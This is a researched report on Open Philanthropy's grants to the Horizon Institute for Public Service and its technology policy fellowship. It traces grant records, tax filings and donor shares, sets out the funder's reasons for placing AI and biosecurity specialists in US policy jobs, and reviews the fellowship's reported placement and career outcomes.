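# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Horizon Institute for Public Service

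## How Open Philanthropy started the fellowship, and what its grant records show

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit in Washington, DC, that helps people with expertise in new technologies find work in US policy. Its main programme, the Horizon Fellowship, trains specialists in artificial intelligence, biotechnology and similar fields, helps them find a post in a federal agency, congressional office or think tank, and funds them while they work there, usually for a year or two. The fellowship is still running. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gave students a deadline of 30 August 2026 for the 2027 cohort.

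Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco organisation that makes grants and advises wealthy donors, funded the fellowship's start. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of the software company Asana. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. It said it changed its name because it was doing more work for donors other than Good Ventures, who supplied more than $100 million in 2024. The fellowship began before that shift, when Open Philanthropy worked mainly for Tuna and Moskovitz.

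### What it means to "recommend" a grant

In its grant records, Open Philanthropy writes that it "recommended" a sum, which is accurate because its staff investigate an organisation and propose an amount, while a separate legal body holds the money and makes the award. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* lists the Good Ventures Foundation and donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts) among the most common payers. Money could also come from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a "social welfare organization" under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, or from Open Philanthropy Advisors, a public charity that houses funds with several donors. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, lists much the same payers in *Our Structure*, with the new name on the Action Fund and the public charity.

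The word "recommended", even if accurate, makes Open Philanthropy sound further from the money than it was. Good Ventures had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the staff as having worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of the organisation's history. The boards also overlapped. Tuna chaired the board of the company that employed the grantmakers, and Moskovitz sat on it. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* lists the couple as holding two of the three seats on the foundation's board.

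Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures can be treated as one donor when the question is who wanted the fellowship to exist. Finding a payment in a tax return requires knowing which body made it, because each paying body reports separately. Good Ventures' website doesn't show which one paid, since it jointly represents the foundation, an investment company and an advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

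### From a hiring problem to a separate nonprofit

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, described its origin in an interview, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). After a PhD in political science and a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, he joined the team that launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He ran a team there that studied the AI workforce, and in 2019 he was also helping CSET recruit. Many of the people he met knew the technology very well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire a policy person and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot thought government in general was losing out as a result, and he knew of very few programmes he could send the technical people to.

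Zwetsloot already knew Open Philanthropy a little because it was CSET's main funder. It was willing to support a fellowship on a trial basis. He had never run a nonprofit and had no tax-exempt body that could receive a grant, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project, which was called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. Zwetsloot says he ran it independently, though under the published terms a fellow could renew a placement only with Open Philanthropy's agreement.

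Open Philanthropy set 15 September 2021 as the deadline for the first class. Fellows going to agencies and think tanks would train part time for eight weeks, with about seven hours a week online and a weekend in Washington. They would then have two months to find a host organisation. Fellows going to Congress would train full time for three weeks with a partner organisation, then spend three weeks looking for an office. Anyone who found no host would leave the programme. The first placement would last 6 months for junior fellows, who were recent graduates working at think tanks, and 12 months for everyone else. Fellows might then serve a second term of the same length.

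Open Philanthropy reported a year later, in its call for a second class, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, that all 15 finalists had found a host. Zwetsloot concluded from one cycle that policy organisations wanted such people and that such people existed. He told the Chronicle that the plan had always been to set up a separate organisation with Open Philanthropy as one of several funders. Charity Navigator, a site that rates charities, lists 2022 as the year the Internal Revenue Service ruled on Horizon's tax status.

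Open Philanthropy seems to have handed the fellowship to Horizon in the middle of a cycle. It advertised the 2023 class under its own name, but the Chronicle captioned a photograph of the 2023 training as one of Horizon fellows. Open Philanthropy no longer runs the programme. It gave the new nonprofit what Zwetsloot calls "launch grants", and Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year on its own.

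### The January 2022 grant

Open Philanthropy's only public record of funding the fellowship is a database entry dated January 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $2,869,940 to support the 2022 cohort. The money went to individual fellows, some of their host organisations, and other costs of running the programme. Open Philanthropy listed the grant under two of its focus areas, "Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

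The payees vary because the 2021 terms set out two ways of paying fellows. Some would receive a scholarship grant directly from Open Philanthropy, while a think tank or partner organisation would pay others, depending mostly on what the host required or preferred.

The entry names all 15 fellows and their hosts, and in a separate set of biographies Open Philanthropy gave each fellow's subject. Together they produce this breakdown:

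| Type of host | Hosts | AI fellows | Biosecurity fellows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and other nonprofits | Brookings Institution (2), Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2), Center for Health Security (2), Center for Democracy and Technology, CSET, Center for Strategic and International Studies, Nuclear Threat Initiative | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Executive branch | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Department of Health and Human Services, Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
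| Congress | Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All hosts | | 10 | 5 | 15 |

A third of the first class worked as government staff. The other two thirds, including all four junior fellows, went to think tanks and similar nonprofits. The congressional group was tiny but reasonably well placed for AI policy, because the fellow in Senator Heinrich's office also supported the Senate AI Caucus.

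The fellows' biographies only partly fit Zwetsloot's story about shut-out technologists. The fellow with Senator Heinrich, a computational astrophysicist who had worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, fits it well, as does a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who had just finished a doctorate in machine learning. But one of the Brookings fellows had been a senior director of congressional and federal relations at the American Psychological Association, and the Pentagon's fellow was a nonproliferation lawyer who had worked at the State Department. The junior fellow at CSET had already held a fellowship there. Open Philanthropy had written that it expected most fellows to have no policy experience but welcomed applicants who had some, and it took several of them.

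Divided by 15, the grant comes to about $191,329 per fellow. That figure includes payments to hosts and programme costs as well as the fellows' pay, and some placements could run for a second year.

Open Philanthropy did not publish pay rates for the first class. For the second, it listed a standard stipend of $105,000, or $70,000 for junior fellows. Fellows also received $15,000 a year for health care, $3,000 for relocation where needed and up to $3,000 a year for professional development. Zwetsloot gave the Chronicle the same two base figures for Horizon's fellows in 2023. He said he did not want to pay so much that the fellowship attracted people who would never work for a government salary afterwards.

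At those rates, a full package for one year comes to $126,000 for a fellow and $91,000 for a junior fellow. One year for eleven fellows and four junior fellows would cost $1.75 million, leaving about $1.12 million of the 2022 grant for training, administration, payments to hosts and second terms. If everyone had stayed for the longest time allowed, two years for fellows and one for junior fellows, the packages alone would have cost about $3.1 million, more than the whole grant. The grant most likely paid for a first term for everyone and some renewals. Open Philanthropy published no split between pay and other costs, so this is only an estimate based on the following year's rates.

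This $2.87 million went to fellows and hosts, though accounts of Horizon's beginnings commonly and wrongly call it seed money for the institute. The entry does not name Horizon, and the recipient organisation field is blank in *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, the Good Ventures foundation's copy of the same entry.

The looser description is partly right, since the grant paid for the trial run that Horizon grew out of, and a new nonprofit with a tested programme is easier to fund than one with only an idea. But the launch grants that Zwetsloot mentions were separate. Counting the 2022 sum as Horizon's income overstates what the institute received and may mean missing the grants it did receive.

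### What the grant databases leave out

Searches for Horizon by name on the Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures sites found no page for these launch grants, or for any other grant in any year that names Horizon as the recipient. Beyond the January 2022 entry, the searches therefore found no amount, date or purpose in the funder's own lists. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* alone lists 2,289 grants, and a name search is less thorough than reading every line, so it could have missed an entry under an unexpected title.

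Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave Horizon $100,000 in 2022. This may have been one of the launch grants, but the searches found no entry for it in Open Philanthropy's grant records.

Neither the subject of Horizon's work nor its closeness to government explains the absence, because Good Ventures listed large grants for training people in AI and for organisations close to the US government. Its entries for June 2025 include $25.6 million in general support for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and $8.3 million for an AI programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

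Open Philanthropy wrote in *Our process for publishing grant pages* that it published "almost all" of its grants. It said it held some back for safety, for instance when a grantee lives under a government that targets people who run charitable projects, or for privacy, when a grantee asked for it. It also held some back to protect their impact, because some grantees work on contentious political issues and publicity could help their opponents prepare. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* keeps the substance of this policy, with "the vast majority" of grants listed and exceptions "in rare cases".

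The privacy and impact exceptions could both plausibly cover an organization that places staff in Congress, but neither policy mentions Horizon, so saying that either exception applied would be a guess. A wish to keep the relationship itself secret is a poor explanation, because Zwetsloot spoke openly about the launch grants in November 2023.

Routine publishing practices could explain some of the gap. Open Philanthropy sometimes put several similar grants on one page, or delayed a page at the grantee's request or because of a backlog. From 2023 it also omitted recipients' names from most pages for grants to individuals, so a later payment to a single fellow would be hard to recognise. Delay looks unlikely for launch grants that Horizon had received by November 2023, since Coefficient Giving says entries typically appear within a few months.

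The rebranding has made grants harder to check. Open Philanthropy stopped writing summary pages for most grants in mid-2025, and Coefficient Giving has replaced the central database with a separate list for each fund. A grant to Horizon could reasonably be listed under the AI, biosecurity or field-building fund, so a reader has to check all three. The funders' tax returns are a better source for the amounts Horizon received.

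## What tax filings show about Horizon's donors

Tax returns fill the largest gap in Open Philanthropy's own records. The Good Ventures Foundation paid Horizon $11,837,990 for general support in the second half of 2022, and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave it another $100,000. Those two gifts were all the money Horizon received in 2022. The sources of its money in 2023 and 2024 are much less clear, because most of it came through intermediaries that don't identify the donor or from donors who don't appear in any public return.

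### Who has to name whom

Most US tax-exempt organisations file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. Those with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can use a shorter form, according to the notes to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. The full form covers income, spending, assets, board members and top salaries. An attachment called Schedule B lists the larger donors, normally everyone who gave $5,000 or more during the year. A charity that draws at least a third of its support from the public can limit the list to donors who gave more than 2% of its contributions.

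The IRS receives the names of Horizon's donors but removes them from the public copy of each return. Civic Intelligence's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reproduces the 2022 return, in which every donor field contains the word "RESTRICTED".

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, have less privacy because their Form 990-PF publicly lists both their donors and the grants they pay. For example, Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023 lists $1.91 billion from Dustin Moskovitz and includes Horizon among the grant recipients.

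Public charities must also name the organisations they support. Searching other organisations' returns for Horizon's name, as data sites such as Grantable do, can therefore show who paid it. But this method doesn't identify every donor. A charity that sponsors donor-advised funds reports that it paid Horizon but not which account holder recommended the gift. Gifts made directly by individuals don't appear either, because individual tax returns are private.

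### Horizon's income and reserves

Horizon's financial year is the calendar year, and its first three returns give these totals:

| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | $11,807,526 |
| 2023 | $3,930,916 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | $11,895,280 |
| 2024 | up to $12,559,669 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | $20,024,961 |

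The 2023 contributions figure comes from Cause IQ, another site that republishes tax data. The table's 2024 figure is a maximum, calculated by subtracting the $532,264 of investment income that Grantable reports from total revenue. Any other income that year would make actual contributions slightly lower.

In 2022, Horizon had two employees, each earning $33,750, and spent most of its small budget on preparing the fellowship and screening applicants. It raised more than fifty times what it spent. In 2023, its first year with fellows to pay, it roughly broke even. In 2024, it raised two and a half times what it spent and ended the year with enough reserves to cover nearly four years of spending at that year's rate.

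None of these figures matches the $2.66 million that The Chronicle of Philanthropy gave for Horizon's first year on its own. The Chronicle published its interview in November 2023, before the financial year ended, so its figure may cover a different twelve months or only part of 2023. The tax returns are the better source for annual spending.

Horizon's tax return for 2025 was due in May 2026, or in November with the usual extension. The data sites Grantable and Civic Intelligence had data only through 2024. Grantable last updated its Horizon page in April 2026.

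### The two gifts of 2022

The Good Ventures grant and the Action Fund's gift add up as follows:

$11,837,990 + $100,000 = $11,937,990

This amount equals Horizon's reported contributions for 2022 to the dollar. The match is strong evidence, and a separate calculation in Horizon's return confirms it.

To count as a public charity, an organisation like Horizon must normally get at least a third of its support from the public. A donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, so a single large donor cannot satisfy the test alone. The charity reports anything above that limit as an excess. Horizon's total support in 2022 was $11,937,990, which made the limit $238,760. Civic Intelligence shows that Horizon reported an excess of $11,599,230, which is exactly what a single gift of $11,837,990 would produce.

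Only one donor can have exceeded the 2% limit. If two had, $238,760 from each would have counted as public support, for a total of at least $477,520, but Horizon reported only $338,760. That one donor gave $11,837,990, and all the others together gave exactly $100,000. The $100,000 includes any gifts from other publicly supported charities, which are exempt from the limit and count in full as public support.

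The $100,000 did not come out of the larger grant. Good Ventures Foundation says it is under "common control" with the Action Fund but reports no cash transfers to any such organization during the year. Horizon seems to have treated the two as separate donors, since combining them would have produced a larger excess than the one it reported.

These two gifts are very probably the "launch grants" that Zwetsloot described. The Good Ventures return doesn't show who recommended them, but the foundation relied on Open Philanthropy for recommendations. Together the gifts total more than four times the January 2022 grant to fellows and hosts.

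Good Ventures made the grant in one payment and, as of June 2023, had not promised Horizon any more money. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* ranks it as the foundation's second-largest single grant of the year, after $17.89 million for CSET. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, received more than either Horizon or CSET, about $26.7 million over four payments.

The same return lists $266,961 in fellowship payments to six of the think tanks and nonprofits that hosted the first class of fellows. These payments appear to be part of the January 2022 grant, and none of that money passed through Horizon's accounts.

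### One grant with three dates

Grantable and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* both date the Good Ventures grant to 2023, while GrantExec lists it under 2024. Horizon recorded the money in 2022.

The difference comes from accounting calendars. Good Ventures' financial year ends in June, and the grant falls in the year that ended in June 2023, which Grantable shortens to "2023". Horizon held $11,807,331 in cash on 31 December 2022, so Good Ventures must have paid between July and December 2022. GrantExec's "2024" is most likely the year Good Ventures filed its return. The foundation signed the return in May 2024, and GrantExec lists total assets of $5.86 billion, which is the June 2023 figure.

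Anyone adding up the funder's support from several sites could treat the three dates as separate grants and count $35.5 million, when Good Ventures paid $11.8 million. If they accepted only the 2023 date, they would find a grant three times as large as all the contributions Horizon received that year.

### Donors after 2022

Grantable lists eleven organisations that have paid Horizon. Apart from the two 2022 donors and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose entry raises a separate problem, they are:

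| Donor | Amount | Grantable's date | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7,527,232 | 2024 | Sponsor of donor-advised funds |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3,398,603 | 2024 | Sponsor of donor-advised funds |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | $300,000 | 2024 | Sponsor of donor-advised funds |
| Guardian of Angels Foundation | $250,000 | 2023 and 2024 | Private foundation |
| Giving What We Can USA | $104,741 | 2024 | Charity that passes on donations |
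| David and Lucile Packard Foundation | $75,000 | 2024 | Private foundation |
| Maurice Amado Foundation | $25,000 | 2023 and 2024 | Private foundation |
| Morgan Stanley Global Impact Funding Trust | $5,000 | 2023 | Sponsor of donor-advised funds |
| Total | $11,685,576 | | |

A similar site called Granted shows the three smaller foundations in Form 990-PF returns, which confirms that they are private foundations giving their own money. They gave $350,000. About 96% of the total came from sponsors of donor-advised funds, so the real donors are unknown.

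The sponsors' names reveal almost nothing about who those donors are. National Philanthropic Trust's *Consolidated Statements of Activities* reports $5.6 billion in grants to charities in the year to June 2024, made on behalf of a great many account holders. A sponsor's return also gives one total per recipient, so the $7.5 million could be one person's gift or several people's. The stated purposes don't help either. National Philanthropic Trust's entry for Horizon lists the purpose as "HEALTH", which is at best a loose description of a technology policy fellowship.

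National Philanthropic Trust's fiscal year also ends in June, so some of the money it reported for 2024 may have reached Horizon in late 2023, but not all of it, because Horizon received only $3.93 million in contributions in all of 2023.

Named payers account for under 4% of Horizon's 2023 contributions. The gifts that Grantable dates to that year total $140,000, excluding the misdated Good Ventures grant. For 2024, named payers account for about $11.5 million of a possible $12.6 million, if all their payments fell within Horizon's calendar year.

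Horizon had a practical reason to look for new donors, because only 2.8% of its 2022 support counted as public, far below the one-third threshold. The IRS gives new charities their first five years to build a broader base, so Horizon has until the end of 2026. After that, a charity that still depends on one family's foundation risks becoming a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. Gifts from the sponsors of donor-advised funds generally count in full as public support, whoever recommended them. Based on figures for 2022 to 2024, gifts from the three large sponsors and the countable part of the Good Ventures grant would bring Horizon to about 40%. That passes the test, but it doesn't show that Horizon has many donors or that they are independent of one another.

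### The Silicon Valley Community Foundation entry

Grantable also lists $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022, with "Education" as the purpose. The foundation sponsors donor-advised funds for many wealthy people in the technology industry, and one of those funds belongs to Good Ventures. The Washington Examiner counts the foundation's support as "millions more dollars" on top of the Good Ventures grant.

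The entry can't be a separate gift within Horizon's 2022 income, because Horizon's return leaves only $100,000 beyond the largest donor's gift, and the Action Fund accounts for that. It also can't be a 2023 or 2024 gift listed under the wrong year. The amount is larger than all of Horizon's contributions in 2023, and the other named gifts leave at most $4.81 million for 2023 and 2024 combined, which is less than the entry. The gifts from the eleven donors Grantable lists total $30.1 million, but Horizon reported at most $28.4 million in contributions over the whole period.

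Several explanations are possible:

- The community foundation may have recorded a grant in 2022 that depended on conditions. Horizon would then have counted the money only as it met them, but at least $1.65 million would have had to arrive in 2025 or later, unless some of the other gifts dated 2024 also came late.
- It may have approved a grant and then cancelled it. Good Ventures could, for instance, have planned to pay from its fund there and then used the foundation instead. This would fit Horizon's accounts, though no filing mentions such a change.
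- The entry may simply be wrong, either in the original return or in the way that data sites matched it to Horizon. Cause IQ carries the same amount, but it draws on the same kind of tax data, so its agreement adds little.

The filings aren't enough to explain the payment. It shouldn't be included in a total of Horizon's income or of Open Philanthropy's support until the community foundation or Horizon explains it.

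### How much came from Open Philanthropy

Whether Horizon is "largely funded by Open Philanthropy" depends on the period. The table includes only the two gifts that the filings link to Open Philanthropy.

| Period | Horizon's contributions | Identified gifts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $11,937,990 | 100% |
| 2023 | $3,930,916 | None | 0% |
| 2024 | up to $12,559,669 | None | 0% |
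| 2022–2023 | $15,868,906 | $11,937,990 | 75% |
| 2022–2024 | up to $28,428,575 | $11,937,990 | 42% |

The description was clearly true at the end of 2022 and still true of the cumulative total at the end of 2023. By the end of 2024, the identified gifts no longer made up a majority.

The 42% is a minimum, because Open Philanthropy listed donor-advised funds among its most common ways of paying, and a grant it recommended could appear in the filings under a sponsor's name. If it recommended the National Philanthropic Trust money, the largest amount from such a sponsor, its share would rise to 68%, but no filing shows that it did. Of the contributions outside the 42%, only about $455,000 came from named organisations that don't sponsor donor-advised funds, so the filings alone can't rule out a share as high as 98%.

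A figure near the top of that range seems unlikely, because Zwetsloot planned for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders, and Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. But both statements come from Horizon, and the public returns are too incomplete to confirm them.

Good Ventures may also have given again under its own name. Grantable's list of Horizon's donors shows only the one grant, but its *Good Ventures Foundation* page shows only some of the 493 grants the foundation made in its 2024 financial year, so a second payment is hard to rule out from that page.

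Dependence can also be measured by comparing the grant with Horizon's spending. Horizon spent $9.68 million in its first three years, and the Good Ventures grant alone could have covered that with more than $2 million left over. Horizon did not simply live off the grant, since it raised other money and its new contributions in 2023 nearly covered its costs. But the grant let it hire staff and commit to paying fellows before it had found any other large donor, and the 42% share of income understates how much this helped a new organisation.

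The returns can't yet show who pays for programmes that Horizon started in 2025 or 2026. Grantable lists a workshop, AIxBio Game Changers, that covers participants' travel and accommodation, but it names no sponsor. Horizon may not have needed one, since it entered 2025 with $19.9 million in net assets. Much of that money came from gifts it received in 2024, most of them made through donor-advised funds.

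## Why Open Philanthropy pays for technology policy staff, and what the fellowship reports

Open Philanthropy paid for the fellowship because it expected US policy to shape the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and it wanted more people who shared its concern about those effects to work on policy. Zwetsloot and Horizon usually give a different reason, the shortage of technical staff in government, which Open Philanthropy hardly mentioned when it advertised the programme. According to Horizon's figures, fellows nearly always find a host and mostly stay in policy work, but the figures don't measure whether the fellows improved any policy or made a catastrophe less likely.

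### Reasons for this fellowship

In its first call for applications, Open Philanthropy wrote that managing the long-term effects of technologies such as AI and biotechnology was one of its top priorities, and that US government policy would influence how these technologies developed. It wanted to help people interested in these areas get policy experience and find out whether the work suited them. It wrote that fellowships "have proven to be a great way to do this", but cited no study of what alumni had gone on to do. It named three older programmes: the science fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, and the Scoville Fellowship, which places junior staff at think tanks.

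Open Philanthropy was more direct in a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers. It wrote that the fellowship would help "grow the community of people" working where US policy overlapped with its "longtermism-motivated work", which included AI and biosecurity. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Open Philanthropy hoped that "some" fellows would keep doing policy work. Others might take AI governance jobs at technology companies or effective altruist organisations, where knowing how government makes policy would help them.

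Staff put more weight on government careers in Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the same forum. They wrote that "a large portion of the value" came from moving fellows into careers that included at least some time in the US government. They thought that if the programme did not run again, the most likely reason would be a lack of staff and contractors for such time-intensive work. A separate nonprofit would solve that problem, but staff didn't mention plans for one.

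### What Open Philanthropy looked for in candidates

In 2021, Open Philanthropy told applicants that, besides enough work experience, it would mainly look for "sufficient alignment" with its longtermist interests and priorities, aptitude for policy work, and some relevant expertise. On the application form, it asked how their interests and plans aligned with its goals. When Open Philanthropy (2022) advertised the second class, it changed the first criterion to alignment with its "priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks" and no longer used the word "longtermist".

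Open Philanthropy gave more weight to communication and other soft skills than to knowledge, because it could teach people how Congress and the agencies work but could not easily change their personalities. Technical depth also mattered less than the programme's name suggests. Open Philanthropy told applicants that Washington uses the term "technology expertise" loosely. Someone who had worked in health technology could usually present that experience as relevant to AI or biosecurity.

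Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) quotes another programme document, which Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy said it was open to applicants who shared its concern with "global catastrophic risks" and the long-run effects of technology, and that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By the time the article appeared, Horizon's own fellowship page no longer contained this language.

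The two statements are compatible, since someone can think catastrophic risks deserve attention and still disagree about how likely they are or which laws would help. Spokespeople for both organisations told Politico that neither screened fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active role in screening even at the start, when Horizon's founders worked as its consultants. Those denials may be narrowly accurate, but Open Philanthropy publicly listed alignment with its priorities as a selection criterion in 2021 and 2022, so the original programme did consider what applicants cared about.

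The first class suggests that the filter was fairly loose. According to the biographies Open Philanthropy published, at least three of the 15 fellows had worked at research centres concerned with existential or long-term risks, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two others had worked on bias or fairness in algorithms, a subject that critics of Open Philanthropy often say deserves as much attention as catastrophic risk. The biographies give the fellows' jobs and degrees but not their opinions, so they aren't enough to determine how much shared interests counted.

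### Reasons for funding policy talent in general

Luke Muehlhauser, the programme officer responsible for the fellowship, also led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), he wrote that his main concern was "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But he often didn't know which policies would make it safer. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe, for example, might reduce the danger, or it might favour development in countries with lower safety standards.

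This kind of uncertainty can make a grant much less attractive. Muehlhauser gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing roughly nothing. On average it produces 40 units, or one for every $25,000. If half of that 60% were instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average would fall to 10 units, or one for every $100,000.

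Funding people is one way around the problem, because someone with policy experience can act on better information later, while campaigning for a particular law commits the funder to that law now. Muehlhauser favoured research, scholarships, career advice, and better training and advice for governments.

He used the Nunn-Lugar Act as an example of what good advice can achieve. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Its experts briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and then helped draft the act, which funded the dismantling of former Soviet weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. A single, unusually successful case is weak evidence of how often such grants succeed.

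Muehlhauser came closest to connecting the general argument with the fellowship in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). He advised people worried about AI to consider spending many years building credibility, so that they would hold useful positions during an "AI crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He guessed that this period, if it came before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He suggested that readers interested in US AI policy consider applying for the fellowship. He said these were his personal views, but he was in charge of the programme, so they are good evidence of what he hoped it would do.

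These documents make a weaker case for funding biosecurity fellows. Muehlhauser thought agreement on strategy had been harder to reach in AI governance than in biosecurity, so the argument for funding people because nobody knows which policies to support applies less to biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's calls for applications treated the two fields together and gave no separate reason for biosecurity.

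By 2025 Open Philanthropy was describing a field-wide shortage of people. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen wrote of a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck" in AI safety and security, and listed fellowships leading to work in nonprofits, government offices and AI companies among the remedies. They also wanted AI safety to stay bipartisan and said they were sceptical of much regulation aimed at smaller harms.

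Coefficient Giving has kept much the same reasoning. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, offered funding for fellowship programmes. Coefficient Giving judged applicants partly on whether they had a plausible way to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. A late-2025 job advertisement, *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, included among its goals the "institutional capacity" to deal with security risks from advanced AI.

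In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, would take over US AI policy from Muehlhauser. In the announcement, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney said philanthropy should help put "thoughtful people in the room to debate the tradeoffs". Neither the announcement nor the job advertisement mentions Horizon, so they explain why Coefficient Giving funds policy talent but not why it would fund Horizon again.

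### The argument step by step

Horizon and its supporters make the fullest case that government lacks technical staff. Horizon told applicants in 2025 that the government "often struggles to find and retain" technical expertise. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommends Horizon to donors in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The charity says that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government, and blames slow, confusing hiring and pay far below what companies offer.

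With that point added, the case for the fellowship has five steps. Open Philanthropy never set them out as one argument, and it stated some much more clearly than others:

| Step | Did Open Philanthropy state it? | Results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Government lacks technical staff | Not in the fellowship calls; Berger and Oehlsen mention a general need for capacity | None |
| Willing specialists lack training and contacts | Partly; it expected most fellows to have no policy experience | None |
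| A paid placement removes both barriers | Yes | All 15 finalists placed in the first class; "nearly 100%" matched by 2026 |
| Fellows stay in policy | As a hope for "some" of them | Over 90% of alumni by 2026 |
| Better-informed policy lowers catastrophic risk | As a general aim of its grants, not in the fellowship calls | None |

### Placement

Horizon has consistently reported placing all or nearly all of its fellows. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing Horizon published in 2025, gives a 100% success rate. In the 2026 call, which Binghamton University republished, Horizon gives the rate as "nearly 100%" and says most fellows receive several offers. The new wording suggests that at least one person did not find a host.

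The placement rate is a weaker result than it looks, because hosts get a full-time worker whose salary Horizon pays. Before the first class started, Open Philanthropy already expected nearly every fellow to find a place. It noted that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each of its fellows in 2020, and that 100 offices had been interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019. Horizon's rate confirms that offices want free skilled staff, but it can't show how much Horizon's training and introductions helped fellows find places.

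### Careers after the fellowship

When Horizon had placed a little over 50 people, Founders Pledge reported that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. By July 2026, Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, and the reported share of alumni moving into full-time roles in policy and government was "over 90%". A small drop is unsurprising as a programme grows.

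But "policy and government" is a broad category. Horizon's figure isn't broken down by employer, so readers can't tell how many alumni joined think tanks and how many went into government, where Open Philanthropy expected much of the value to come from. The figure also doesn't cover how long people stayed. In one case, Politico confirmed with the host, the Senate Commerce Committee, that it had hired its AI fellow as a full-time employee.

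The larger problem is that many fellows might have worked in policy anyway. Horizon selects people who want such careers, and at least five of the first 15 fellows had already worked in or for federal agencies, including the State Department and the Federal Trade Commission. A fair test would compare the share of fellows working in government several years later with the share of applicants who narrowly missed selection. Horizon's published figures include no comparison group.

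Founders Pledge looked into this question by interviewing several current and former fellows and several other people in US policy, all of whom praised Horizon's ability to secure good placements. The fellows said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and that they planned to continue. Founders Pledge still thought it was "too early to confidently evaluate" the effect on careers. It recommended Horizon as one of the best options for donors in this area and argued that more money could expand the work without necessarily displacing other funders.

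These interviews are useful outside evidence, but they can't replace a comparison. Founders Pledge doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how it chose them, and it doesn't mention speaking to rejected applicants. Its case for Horizon also depends less on catastrophic risk than Open Philanthropy's does. It argues that technical knowledge helps government avoid both too much and too little regulation, which a donor could accept without sharing Open Philanthropy's worries about AI.

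### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Horizon's broader totals are harder to interpret. It counts more than 150 career transitions across all its programmes by the end of 2025 and says applications more than tripled that year. The first number must include many people who were never fellows, since Horizon had only a little over 100 fellows and alumni by mid-2026. Some may have come through the Career Accelerator, a part-time remote programme that Horizon launched in April 2025. Horizon's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* lists 45 participants in the second cohort, 15 approved career grants and a plan to serve 100 to 150 people a year. Helping someone through a short course is a smaller intervention than paying their salary for a year, so a combined total is a poor measure of the fellowship. The rise in applications shows more interest in policy work, but growing public attention to AI could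 also explain that interest.

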